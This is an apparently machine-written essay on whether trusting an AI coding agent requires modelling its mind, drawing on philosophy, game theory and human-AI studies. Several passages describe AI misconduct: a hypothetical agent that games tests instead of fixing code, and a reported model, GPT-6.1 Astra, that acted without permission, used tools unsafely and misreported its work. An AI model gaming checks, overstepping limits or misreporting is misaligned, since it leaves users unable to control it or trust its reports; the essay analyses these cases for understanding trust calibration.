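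Baier, Jones and Hardin require the trustor to know more about the trustee's mind than Castelfranchi and Falcone do, because she must know why the trustee will act as well as whether he will. Hawley requires less, because a promise is a public act. The programmer can know that the contractor agreed to the job while knowing little about what he wants from it.

The case of infants also counts against the argument. The philosopher Paul Faulkner holds that any account of trust must cover infants, who trust their mothers without thinking anything further about them. Children generally do not pass standard false-belief tasks until about age four, so if infants trust, some trust exists without a theory of mind as psychologists test for it. Castelfranchi and Falcone could answer that they are describing an agent who decides whether to delegate, which an infant does not do.

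The other case is parents who leave their teenagers in charge of the house. They think the teenagers may well abuse this, but hope that being trusted will make them more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and it seems to lack the expectation that the argument starts from. The philosopher Kelsall answers that trust is a belief about how someone would act if one relied on them. On this view, the parents rely on their children without yet trusting them, because they lack that belief. Whether or not this counts as trust, the parents are using a theory of mind, because their plan depends on how being trusted will affect a teenager.

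Many philosophers infer from accounts like Baier's that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports that some call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense", because an AI has no goodwill and cannot respond to commitments. Jones took a less strict view in 1996, writing that people can only rely on machinery but can trust agents, "natural or artificial".

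Ordinary speakers do not seem to share the philosophers' reservation. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This doesn't settle whether an AI can betray anyone, but under Lee and See's definition, trust requires only the attitude that an agent will help in a risky situation. A person can have that attitude towards a coding agent. It remains open whether the attitude has to include a view of the agent's mind.

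### Testing the premises

Trusting an object does not require a theory of mind. Someone who crosses a bridge depends on it and could be hurt, but needs beliefs only about its strength and condition. Nguyen uses the example of an old climbing rope to answer the suggestion that this person really trusts the engineers. A climber cannot tell from the manufacturer's intentions whether the rope will still hold after years of use and abuse. Castelfranchi and Falcone can agree that trust in objects needs no theory of mind, because they limit the requirement to trustees with goals.

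Someone who knows an agent's record can sometimes judge what it will do without ascribing intentions to it. Suppose a programmer knows nothing about how a coding agent works, but knows that 64% of its billing patches were good. She can expect about the same share of similar patches to be good, and use that to decide whether to merge the next one. If the agent sometimes skips part of a job, the record includes those failures too, so she needn't know whether it was unable to do the work or could have done it but didn't. Faulkner calls reliance combined with this kind of prediction "predictive trust", and considers it a real form of trust, although one that nobody can betray.

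The agent's record helps only if the next job is like the earlier ones. Suppose the agent has so far worked on a copy of the billing service with thorough tests, and the programmer now moves it to an older service with few tests and gives it access to the live customer database. She can't tell from the record alone whether the agent tries to make the billing correct or only to make the tests pass, because with thorough tests both aims lead to nearly the same patches. In the older service, an agent that aims only to pass the tests can succeed while customers still pay twice.

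To predict what the agent will do there, she needs some model of it, though not necessarily a model of a mind. The generalization that it does badly on code where two processes run at once also applies to new services, and it doesn't refer to beliefs or goals. Ascribing a goal is more useful when the agent can reach the same end in many ways. If she thinks it is trying to make the tests pass, she can foresee that it might change the code, weaken a test or add a special case that only the tests trigger. A list of its past mistakes would include only the methods it has already used.

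An agent's record is even less informative when its goals oppose the trustor's. If a rival company offered the shop its best engineer to repair the billing, his skill would be a reason for concern. He might do excellent work for months and do damage only when it was advantageous. The trust-based defector in Han and colleagues' model behaved like this. Until it defected, its record was identical to an honest partner's, so the trustor could have told them apart only by knowing something about their goals or incentives.

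Hostility alone does not rule out trust, though. Kelsall describes Sarah, who needs a cat sitter and whose mortal enemy, Anna, adores cats. Sarah knows that Anna would look after the cat as well as a friend would and would observe a truce while doing so. Kelsall concludes that Sarah trusts Anna with this one task. Sarah's judgement depends on what Anna wants for cats and is hardly affected by Anna's general ill will. The theory of mind needed for trust can therefore be small, as long as it covers the goals that bear on the task.

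### A partner whose code can be read

Some computer scientists have studied partners that can inspect each other completely. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), two players of a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program to choose their move. The game is played only once, so neither player can build a track record, but each program can read the other's text before choosing. Tennenholtz has both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

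If both players submit Tennenholtz's program, the texts match and both cooperate, so with the payoffs from the previous section each gets 1. If one player submits a different program, hoping to get the 2 that a defector gets from a cooperator, the texts no longer match. The other program then defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither can gain by switching alone. In ordinary game theory, by contrast, each player in a single round does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Tennenholtz also proves that, in games with any number of players, programs of this kind can sustain every outcome that the players' strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could limit them to.

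The programs only compare two pieces of text, so nobody ascribes a belief or a goal to anything here. The comparison is fragile because one extra space in either program makes the texts differ, and both programs then defect. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, so they can cooperate with programs written differently from themselves. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs that simulate each other cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they have access to the same random numbers.

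It is doubtful that the players here trust each other, so this is a doubtful counterexample to the claim that trust requires a theory of mind. Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which then also cooperates. A player who submits it can therefore never end up with less than 0, the payoff from mutual defection. The player doesn't risk a loss if the other behaves badly, and Mayer and colleagues and Lee and See both define trust as requiring vulnerability. The result shows that agents can cooperate without trust when they can verify each other.

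The programmer cannot do this with her coding agent. Even if its developer gave her the complete system, it would consist largely of numbers set by training, and she could not tell from them what it would do in the billing service. Nguyen makes the related point that the builders of machine-learning systems often do not understand how those systems work.

### Trust as a substitute for modelling

According to a rival tradition, people trust because they cannot model everyone they depend on. Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist Georg Simmel placed trust between knowledge and ignorance, since knowing everything about a person makes trust unnecessary and knowing nothing leaves no reason for it. Luhmann later argued that trust reduces complexity, because a person who trusts can act as though some things that could go wrong will not. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves call trust "a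 way to exploit ignorance" in their 2020 chapter.

Nguyen develops the idea furthest, describing one form of trust as an unquestioning attitude, which means relying on something while putting its reliability out of mind. A walker who trusts firm ground thinks about other things. On a muddy field full of gopher holes, she still relies on the ground but examines every step, so she does not trust it. Nguyen also quotes a manual's advice to trail runners never to trust stiles and bridges they have not tested. The runners still have to cross them, so the advice is to pay attention while doing so. He argues that because people's minds are limited, they could not manage without taking many things for granted.

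If Nguyen is right, modelling the trustee conflicts with trusting it. A programmer who keeps asking what the agent is really trying to do is questioning it, and so does not trust it in his sense. Baier made a similar observation when she called trust a fragile plant that may not survive having its roots inspected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home, then secretly follows in another car to make sure. This view is close to the definition in the previous section, where Han and colleagues defined trust as checking less often.

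The best reply is that a person can have a model without consulting it all the time. Nguyen describes the unquestioning attitude as a general disposition, which can come from deliberation and which a person can still suspend. Something has to prompt them to suspend it at the right moment. A runner who knows that wet wood is slippery slows down at a stile and can ignore the path the rest of the way. Similarly, the programmer might merge web patches without questioning them, but stop and question the agent when it asks for the database password, because her model of the agent includes what it needs for a web patch.

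The reply does not show that everyone who trusts has such a model. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study had largely stopped questioning the agent, apparently from habit. Nguyen's account describes such people better than Castelfranchi and Falcone's does. But their case also shows the danger of an unquestioning attitude without a model, since nothing about the dangerous commands prompted them to stop. Nguyen thinks there are several forms of trust, and he does not want to replace the accounts that trace trust to the trustee's attitudes. He thinks a person may stop questioning someone because they believe in that person's goodwill.

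### Whether an AI has a mind to model

An AI system might have no beliefs or goals for a theory of its mind to describe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to use such theories without first settling what minds are. He distinguished three stances that people can take to predict a system. With the physical stance, they work from its physical state and the laws of nature. With the design stance, they assume that it will work as designed, as when someone sets an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. With the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, then predict that it will do what serves those wants.

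Dennett often used chess computers as an example. The machine's physical state is far too complicated for an opponent to work from, and even its program is hard to follow move by move. But a player who assumes that it wants to win and can see the threats on the board will predict many of its moves. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour people can reliably and extensively predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, and that nothing further is needed inside it. On this view, the programmer may say that the agent "thinks customers can click the button only once" if this helps her predict its patches, without having to decide whether it is conscious.

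Critics object that this attributes minds too easily, since a thermostat could be said to want the room at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a limiting case. A more practical problem for the programmer is that the stance assumes rationality. A coding agent may solve a hard problem and then call a function that does not exist, which no sensible combination of beliefs and goals explains. Dennett advised falling back on the design stance for errors like these, and a design-stance generalization ("it invents function names for rarely used libraries") does predict them better. A good model of an AI will therefore probably combine the two stances.

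The intentional stance is enough for Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, because their trustor ascribes mental states to the trustee to judge what it will do. It is less adequate for Baier's account of betrayal, which depends on the trustee caring about the trustor. An agent that only behaves as if it had goodwill may be just as predictable as one that has it, but it does not care about the trustor. People still evaluate AI systems in moral terms. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, which concerns whether a system works, from moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. They note that people can have moral trust in a system that is not a moral agent. For example, people strongly distrust autonomous weapons largely because they consider them less moral than soldiers, even though such weapons could be more efficient on the battlefield.

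### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

A recent decision by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, shows that an AI system can become more competent but less willing to respect users' limits. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do complex tasks with less human help. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, internal tests found that the model had become better at such tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished, but worse at staying within the limits that users set.

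Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests GPT-6.1 Astra carried on without asking for permission, or used external tools when this was unsafe. The model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

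A programmer who judged the model by the share of tasks it finished might have trusted it more than its predecessor. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, its ability rose, but its disposition to do what the user wanted, within the user's limits, fell. They list persistence as a reason for trust, but here it was part of the problem. Jain described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within the permitted scope. The persistence that helps an agent finish a billing fix could also lead it to use a password without permission. So the programmer has to know what the agent persists in, and whether it treats her limits as part of its goal or as obstacles to it.

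The inaccurate reports also affect anyone who relies on a track record. If an agent misdescribes what it did and the programmer bases her record on its descriptions, the record will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

The evidence is limited because the press reports are based on the company's own account and a Wall Street Journal article, and they do not give the rates at which the model overstepped or misreported. The case also does not prove that people need mental terms to describe it. Someone could describe it from the design stance by saying that training against laziness produced a system that continues past stop conditions. But that person would still be judging what the system tends to pursue separately from what it can do, which is the part of Castelfranchi and Falcone's argument that the case supports.

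### What survives of the claim

The strongest defensible version of the claim that trust requires a model of a mind is about calibrated trust in agents that choose their own means. For trust in such an agent to stay calibrated when the situation or the agent's incentives change, the trustor needs a model of what the agent will try to do, as well as of what it can do. She need not consult this model at every step, and it can be as narrow as Sarah's view of Anna and cats. It does not have to describe a mind in any sense richer than Dennett's. A purely mechanical description would be enough if it predicted the agent's choices equally well in new situations. But for an agent that can fix a fault, weaken a test or look for a password, a description in terms of beliefs and goals is usually the shortest one that a busy programmer can use.

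## Trust computed from beliefs about the other agent

A programmer who tries to predict what her coding agent will do is seldom sure which model of it is right, so she may hold several and believe some more than others. Two formal accounts describe how to compute trust from such beliefs. In the first, by Zahedi and colleagues, whose threshold rule appeared earlier, a person judges a machine. The second comes from an economic game between two people, in which the trustee knows that the trustor is forming a view of her and can try to influence it.

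### From candidate models to a degree of trust

In Zahedi and colleagues' framework, a model describes what an agent can do, what each action costs, what situation it starts in and what goal it has. From such a description, a person can work out which plan the agent would choose. The framework has three parts:

- The agent's own model, which determines what it actually does.
- The person's candidate models of the agent. Each might be the true one, and the person gives each a probability.
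- The person's model of the task, which is their idea of how the agent should ideally do it. It may come from their own skill, from watching experienced users or from the rules of their workplace.

The model of the task sets the expectation that the agent has to meet, which the researchers call a contract, as Jacovi, Miller and colleagues do. Trust depends on a sum over the candidates:

P(contract) = Σ P(contract | model) · P(model).

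For each candidate model of the agent, the person estimates how likely such an agent is to fulfil the contract, weights this estimate by the probability that the model is correct, and adds up the results. An agent is more likely to fulfil the contract if it has a plan that takes little effort than if its only plan takes a lot. The degree of trust can be any quantity that rises with this sum, so the framework predicts whether an observation will raise or lower trust, but not by how many points on a questionnaire.

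Lee and See's three bases of trust each correspond to something in a candidate model: performance to what the agent can do, purpose to its goal, and process to how close its best plan comes, in cost, to the plan the person considers ideal.

Suppose a person wants to know whether a robot will lift a heavy block. She knows the robot is either strong or weak and thinks the two are equally likely. A strong robot succeeds 95% of the time and a weak one 5%. Before she sees the robot do anything, her trust is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5.

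The robot then lifts the block. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies each candidate's old probability by the chance that such a robot would have lifted the block. This gives 0.475 for the strong robot and 0.025 for the weak one, which she rescales to 0.95 and 0.05 so that they add up to 1. Her trust that the robot will lift the block again is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

Someone without candidate models could count successes. A standard rule treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, which gives an estimate of (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). The estimate is 0.67 after one successful lift and exceeds 0.905 only after nine in a row. The person with two candidates learns faster because she already knows that robots are either very good or very bad at this, so a single lift nearly settles which kind she has.

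| What she has seen | Trust based on the two candidates | Estimate from counting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One lift | 0.905 | 0.67 |
| Two lifts | 0.948 | 0.75 |
| One failure | 0.095 | 0.33 |
| Six lifts and four failures | 0.948 | 0.58 |

Zahedi and colleagues call trust calibrated when the sum equals the true probability that this agent, given its own model, will fulfil the contract. If the robot is strong, the true probability is 0.95, so trust of 0.905 is slightly too low. But one weak robot in 20 will lift the block by luck on its first attempt, and trust of 0.905 in that robot is far too high. A person can therefore reason correctly from what she knows and still be badly calibrated for a while.

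### When the true model is missing

The last row of the table shows a more lasting problem. If the robot has a worn gripper and lifts the block 60% of the time, neither of her candidates is true. Each lift multiplies her odds that the robot is strong by 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05), and each failure divides them by 19. Her trust therefore depends only on the difference between the number of lifts and failures, so six lifts and four failures leave her as trusting as two lifts and no failures would.

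More evidence does not correct her estimate, because it only makes her more certain of whichever candidate is less wrong. After 60 lifts in 100 attempts, her trust is almost exactly 0.95, while someone who just counted successes would estimate 0.60. If the robot lifted the block 40% of the time, her trust would settle near 0.05.

Keeping even a small probability for a third kind of robot would protect her. If she had given 1% to a robot that succeeds 60% of the time and split the rest equally between the other two, the same six lifts and four failures would have brought her trust to 0.66. But she would have had to think of such a robot first, and the framework does not explain where candidates come from. Zahedi and colleagues assume only that some candidates can do the task about as well as the person's ideal, which does not ensure that the true model is among them.

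Even when the true model is on the list, observation may not identify it, because two candidates may predict the same behaviour. In the earlier example, the programmer might begin by thinking it equally likely that the agent tries to make the billing correct or only to make the tests pass. On a well-tested service, either kind of agent writes good patches 95% of the time, so the two candidates are still equally likely after 48 good patches out of 50.

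She now considers moving the agent to the older service with few tests, where she expects success rates of 95% for the first kind of agent and 30% for the second. Her trust there is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30, or about 0.63. Counting alone gives 49/52, or 0.94. With the earlier payoffs, the threshold is 0.7, so she would merge the patches if she relied on the count and decline them if she relied on her beliefs about the two kinds of agent. However, the 0.63 depends heavily on the even odds she started with, which the 50 patches did not test.

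### The robot experiment

To see whether trust changes as the framework predicts, Zahedi and colleagues recruited 123 people online and asked them to imagine choosing a robot for their company. Participants read about a task, saw a picture of the robot and answered 15 questions about their trust in it. They then watched a video of the robot at work and answered the questions again. Each participant saw one of six videos, a good and a bad one for each of three tasks.

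In the performance task, the robot had to put a heavy block on another block, and participants knew that it was equally likely to be strong enough or too weak. In the process task, it had to put a purple block in a bowl, and participants were told that it should always work in the easiest way. In the good video, it took a purple block within easy reach. In the bad one, it moved two red blocks to reach another purple block underneath. In the purpose task, two people were competing to stack blocks, and the participant wanted the robot to help a friend. In the bad video, it helped the friend's rival.

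The table gives the change in total trust as Cohen's d, which expresses it in standard deviations.

| Video | Change in trust (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the heavy block | +1.14 | < 0.001 |
| Fails to lift it and stops | −1.47 | < 0.001 |
| Takes the block within easy reach | +0.97 | 0.001 |
| Takes the needlessly long route and succeeds | +0.65 | 0.02 |
| Helps the friend | +0.66 | 0.02 |
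| Helps the rival | −0.15 | 0.33 |

The researchers had predicted that every bad video would lower trust. Only the video of the failed lift clearly did, and trust in the robot that took the long route rose. Scores on the performance questions rose most for this robot (d = 1.21), while scores on the process questions hardly changed (d = 0.10). Participants may have noticed the detour but cared more that the block ended up in the bowl. The evidence for the rise in total trust is moderate, because the p-value comes from a one-sided test for an increase, whereas the researchers had predicted a decrease. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.04.

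Zahedi and colleagues attribute the rise to the video also showing that the robot could do the task and was pursuing the user's goal. This is plausible, because participants had not seen the robot at work before the video and may have doubted that it could do the job. But the explanation makes the framework harder to test. The framework predicts a rise if a participant's contract was "puts the block in the bowl", but a fall if the contract was "puts the block in the bowl in the easiest way". The researchers did not measure which contract participants had in mind or the probability they gave to each kind of robot. The experiment therefore shows that trust usually rises after good news about a robot and falls after bad news, but it does not test the sum used to compute trust.

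The result for the robot that helped the rival may have more to do with the questionnaire. The questions about purpose cover, for example, whether the participant has faith that the robot will complete its task when they are not sure it will, but not whose side the robot is on. The groups were also small, with 18 to 22 people per video. The same people answered twice, but the reported degrees of freedom match a test for two separate groups, which usually makes small changes harder to detect.

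### A game in which the trustee can shape the evidence

The robots in these videos behaved the same whatever the viewer thought of them. Between people, the trustee may behave well precisely because she wants to be trusted. Researchers study this with the multi-round trust game, in which one player is the investor and the other the trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units of money and sends the trustee as much of it as he likes. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee then returns as much as she likes. If he sends a and she returns r, the payoffs for the round are:

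investor: 20 − a + r

trustee: 3a − r

If he sends all 20 and she returns half of the 60 she receives, each ends up with 30. If she returns nothing, she has 60 and he has nothing, although he could have kept his 20.

Perfectly rational players who cared only about money would never exchange anything. In the tenth and last round, the trustee gains nothing by returning money, so the investor sends none. The trustee then has no reason to return money in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. But real investors sent about half of their money on average in the 93 pairs that Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017) analysed in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction*.

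One explanation is that people dislike ending up with more than their partner. Ray, King-Casas and colleagues, in *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games*, and Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, represent this with a guilt parameter, which the second group writes as α:

utility = own payoff − α · max(own payoff − partner's payoff, 0).

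In the last round, each unit the trustee returns costs her 1 but narrows the gap between the two players' payoffs by 2, which reduces her guilt by 2α. She therefore returns half only if α is above 0.5. If α is 0.4, keeping all 60 is worth 60 − 24 = 36 to her, more than the 30 she gets from an even split. If α is 1, keeping all 60 is worth 60 − 60 = 0 to her.

The investor does not know the trustee's α. He starts by treating several possible values as equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each return. This is like judging the robot, with values of α as the candidates, except that the trustee chooses what evidence he gets. In one of Ray and colleagues' simulated games, the investor sends 15 in the first round, and a trustee with low guilt returns 30, although 20 would have made their payoffs equal. His probability that she has high guilt rises from 0.5 to about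 0.75, and he sends all 20 in the next round. After that she returns less and he cuts his investments, so in rounds 5 and 7 she becomes generous again to win him back, which the researchers call coaxing.

### Levels of reasoning

To coax the investor, the trustee has to realise that he is learning about her. The models represent this reasoning with levels. A level 0 investor learns about the trustee's guilt but assumes she is not learning about him. A level 1 trustee assumes she is playing against a level 0 investor, so she can predict how her returns will change his beliefs. A level 2 investor assumes he is playing against a level 1 trustee, so he expects her to coax him. A level 0 player has a first-order model of the partner, and a level 1 player also has a second-order model.

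This reasoning has no highest level, since the trustee can think about what the investor thinks she thinks of him, and so on. Economists handle this by looking for an equilibrium, and at least one exists if both players start with the same beliefs about the possible types of player and both know this. But computing an equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as games get larger, and Ray and colleagues consider the computation infeasible for a complex game with many rounds.

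Ray and colleagues therefore have every player assume that the partner reasons exactly one level below them, down to a player who doesn't learn at all. They give two reasons for this. A finite hierarchy of beliefs can approximate the equilibrium of an infinite one as closely as desired, and experiments with other games suggest that people take only about 1.5 steps of reasoning on average. Hula, Vilares and colleagues later simulated higher levels in the trust game and found no qualitatively new behaviour above level 4.

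The value of a higher level also depends on the planning horizon, which is how many rounds ahead a player looks. Earlier studies of the game could compute plans for only two rounds ahead because the possibilities multiply quickly. Even with only five options per player in each round, seven rounds can unfold in about 1.8 billion ways. Hula, Montague and Dayan instead simulate a sample of possible futures. For each one, they draw a type of partner from the player's current beliefs and play the game forward. They then average the results.

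In the simulations below, the investor has an α of 1 and the trustee has an α of 0.4, so the trustee cooperates only while it benefits her.

| Investor | Trustee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, plans 7 rounds ahead | Level 1, plans 7 rounds ahead | He believes until near the end that she has high guilt, and she exploits him |
| Level 2, plans 7 rounds ahead | Level 1, plans 7 rounds ahead | He stays wary and cuts his investments soon after she turns greedy |
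| Level 0, plans 2 rounds ahead | Level 1, plans 2 rounds ahead | She exploits him too early and builds much less trust |
| Level 2, plans 2 rounds ahead | Level 1, plans 7 rounds ahead | She exploits him for almost the whole game |

The last row shows that understanding the partner better is not enough if the partner plans further ahead. Level 1 reasoning also has uses other than deception. A trustee with an α of 1 returns more at level 1 than at level 0, because she foresees that this will persuade a cautious investor to send more.

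Ray and colleagues also report that level 1 investors earned the most and level 0 investors the least. This finding is doubtful because Hula, Montague and Dayan prove that investors at the two levels behave identically in this game. A level 0 trustee sees no benefit in planning, so he acts like a trustee who does not model the investor. They suggest that some of the differences between levels in the earlier work came from numerical approximations.

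### How well the models fit real players

Researchers can also estimate a real player's level, guilt and planning horizon by finding the values that make the player's choices most likely under the model. *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* (Xiang, Ray and colleagues, 2012) used such a model to sort players from 195 pairs by low, medium or high depth of thought. When Hula, Montague and Dayan reanalysed the data, they found that this model gave the trustees' actual choices a typical probability of about 21%, not significantly better than the 20% from guessing randomly among five options. Their own model gave the choices of both investors and trustees a probability of about 31%.

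In the reanalysis, investors who had briefly met the trustee before the game reasoned at lower levels than those with an anonymous partner, but their planning horizons were not significantly shorter. The researchers suggest that people think less about possible deception once they have met someone. When they tested the method on simulated players, it recovered players' guilt reliably but slightly overestimated trustees' levels of reasoning. It also tended to mistake far-sighted investors for short-sighted ones when the trustee was impulsive, because planning ahead gained the investor nothing against such a partner.

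Hula, Vilares and colleagues then looked at where the model failed. In 55 of their 93 pairs, the trustee had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, which often involves sudden breakdowns of trust. The model overestimated what investors sent to these trustees by about 40%. In one of these pairs, the investor twice responded to a poor return by sending nothing in the next round. The model reproduced the first of these responses in only 11% of simulated games and the second in 13.5%.

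One of the researchers' two additions is a form of risk aversion, which multiplies the value of the money the investor keeps by a factor ω. Suppose he expects to get 25 back if he sends all 20. With an ω of 1 he sends it, but with an ω of 1.4 the 20 he could keep feels like 28, so he keeps it. His beliefs about the trustee are the same in both cases. A small investment can therefore reflect caution rather than distrust, which again shows the difference between reliance and trust.

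The other addition is irritation, which makes a player more likely to ignore what they have learned about the partner and act selfishly after a worse return than expected. A better return than expected reverses this. With both additions, the typical probability the model assigned to an investor's actual choice rose from about 27% to 44%, and the two collapses appeared in 50% of simulated games. The final model uses seven parameters to explain ten choices per player, which the researchers call uncomfortable, though it also did better on a measure that penalizes extra parameters.

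Irritation also illustrates the missing-candidate problem between two people. In one simulation, the investor becomes irritated after a poor return and sends little. If the trustee had thought it 50% likely that the investor could become irritated, she raises this to 58%, makes a generous return and repairs the relationship. If she had been 99.9% sure that he could not, she can't make sense of his reaction and doesn't placate him. He then invests little for the rest of the game, and both earn far less than they could have.

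A good fit doesn't prove that people reason in levels. Hula, Montague and Dayan acknowledge that a model with many more types of partner and no levels could in principle produce the same behaviour. They prefer levels because they are easier to interpret psychologically and because brain-imaging studies found different responses in players classified as reasoning at high and low levels.

### What the two accounts assume and leave out

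| | Zahedi and colleagues | Trust-game models |
|---|---|---|
| What the trustor is unsure about | What the agent can do, what its goal is and how it works | The partner's guilt, and in the later version also whether the partner gets irritated |
| Whether the trustee responds to the trustor's beliefs | No | Yes, from level 1 up |
| What the trustor decides | Whether to accept one decision | How much to send in each of ten rounds |
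| What the researchers compared with the model | Answers to a questionnaire | Choices that affected both players' earnings |

The first account suits a coding agent that works the same way whether or not the programmer trusts it. If the agent behaves differently when it expects her to check, she needs something closer to the second, because its good patches may be meant to coax her into trusting it. But the trust game leaves out incompetence, since a trustee can always return the money if she wants to, while an agent may try to fix the billing and fail. Neither account covers a partner who is both fallible and strategic, although the game could be extended to make the investor unsure of the trustee's ability too.

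Both accounts also assume that people update by Bayes' rule. People who update too little, like those in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, would still trust a robot more after seeing it lift a block, but their trust would rise from 0.5 to something less than 0.905.

These accounts also do not represent how much the trustor relies on its model of the other agent. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026) simulates an agent that plays a trust game with four partners and tracks how well it can predict each one. The agent commits more firmly to its plans with partners it predicts well, including those who reliably cheat. Its confidence in a partner tended to be lower when that partner's responses were more surprising (a correlation of −0.66) and was almost unrelated to how much money the agent earned (0.09).

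When one of the partners turned hostile in round 31, confidence from the earlier rounds continued to influence the agent's choices and delayed its adjustment. The agent still earned slightly more in these games than one without the confidence mechanism. The partners followed fixed scripts and no people took part, so it is still unknown whether human trustors keep confidence separate from belief in this way.

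## Whether people who model an AI better work better with it

Both formal accounts in the previous section describe how a person's model of another agent should shape their trust in it. Whether people with better models work better with an AI is a separate question. To study it, some researchers have tested whether people know when an AI will be wrong, while others have looked for signs that people consider what the AI knows.

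### The error boundary

The simplest useful model of an AI is a rule for when it is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the true rule the AI's error boundary. It separates the inputs the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. A person's mental model is their own version of this rule, based only on the features they can see. The programmer has such a model if she thinks her agent's patches are good except where two processes run at once.

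Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how people learn an AI's error boundary. Online workers saw assembly-line objects that differed in features such as colour, shape and size, and an AI called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. A worker who accepted the label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A worker who pressed a "compute" button instead got the correct label but earned nothing. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could get a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

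With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. Suppose Marvin is right about 80% of all objects and wrong about every small circle. Half of the small circles are red, and another 20% of the objects are small but not circles. A worker's average earnings then depend on what she believes about Marvin's errors.

| What the worker believes | What she declines | Earnings per object |
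|---|---|---|
| Marvin is right 80% of the time, with no pattern | Nothing | 0 cents |
| Marvin is wrong about small red circles | 10% of objects | 1.6 cents |
| Marvin is wrong about all small objects | 40% of objects | 2.4 cents |
| Marvin is wrong about small circles | 20% of objects | 3.2 cents |

The first worker knows Marvin's overall accuracy exactly and earns nothing from it. A partly wrong rule still helps, and here one that is too broad costs less than one that is too narrow, because mistakes are expensive. One real worker went through the second stage in the table. She learned to decline small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and worked out only after about 45 rounds that colour did not matter.

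Most workers improved with practice, but some boundaries were easier to learn than others. Workers scored higher when all of Marvin's errors fell under one combination of features, such as red squares, than when they fell under two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose, since workers had more possible rules to consider. But for a given number of visible features, workers did better when a single combination included more of them, which the researchers attribute to the errors being more specific.

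The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. As long as Marvin was always right outside the boundary, the share of workers who chose the better action rose over time, even if Marvin was sometimes right inside it. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside, and the share stayed close to half. This may be partly because accepting a label outside the boundary now earned 1 cent on average instead of 4, so workers who declined every label gave up little.

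The study had 25 workers per condition, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying. This may also have excluded some who tried and failed to learn the boundary, so the results could make learning look easier than it is.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion study by the same researchers, gives stronger evidence that workers' mental model of the AI matters. The researchers updated Marvin halfway through a game of 150 objects, which raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the new version made mistakes on objects that the old one had labelled correctly, workers' knowledge of Marvin was out of date, and they earned less than they would have without the update. An equally accurate update that introduced no new kinds of mistake raised their earnings.

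The same can happen outside the game. Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple model that predicts hospital deaths, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. Its overall performance improved, but it got wrong 60% of the cases that the earlier version had got right. The programmer runs a similar risk whenever the developer replaces the model behind her coding agent.

### Predicting what an AI will answer

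Learning a real system's errors is harder than learning Marvin's, because no short rule describes them. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, tested whether people could learn the errors of Vicki, a system that answered questions about pictures. Vicki's accuracy on a standard test was 62.2%, compared with 83.3% for people. It had habits that a person might notice, such as often answering "2" when asked how many of something a picture showed. It also settled on an answer after only half the question in 49% of cases.

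In one task, people saw a picture and a question and predicted whether Vicki, an AI that answers questions about pictures, would answer correctly. In a harder task, they predicted its exact answer from 1,000 possibilities. People did better than chance, and seeing 50 examples of Vicki's answers improved their predictions. Information about its internal state did not improve them, whether it showed how confident Vicki was in its top answers or which parts of the picture and question it had attended to.

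The researchers call this skill a "theory of AI's mind". But a person can expect the answer "2" from habit, without attributing any belief to Vicki. The experiments also tested only prediction, so they do not show whether people who predicted Vicki well would have worked better with it.

People may not look for patterns in an AI's errors if they expect it to be good at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems that scored about as well as the human partners.

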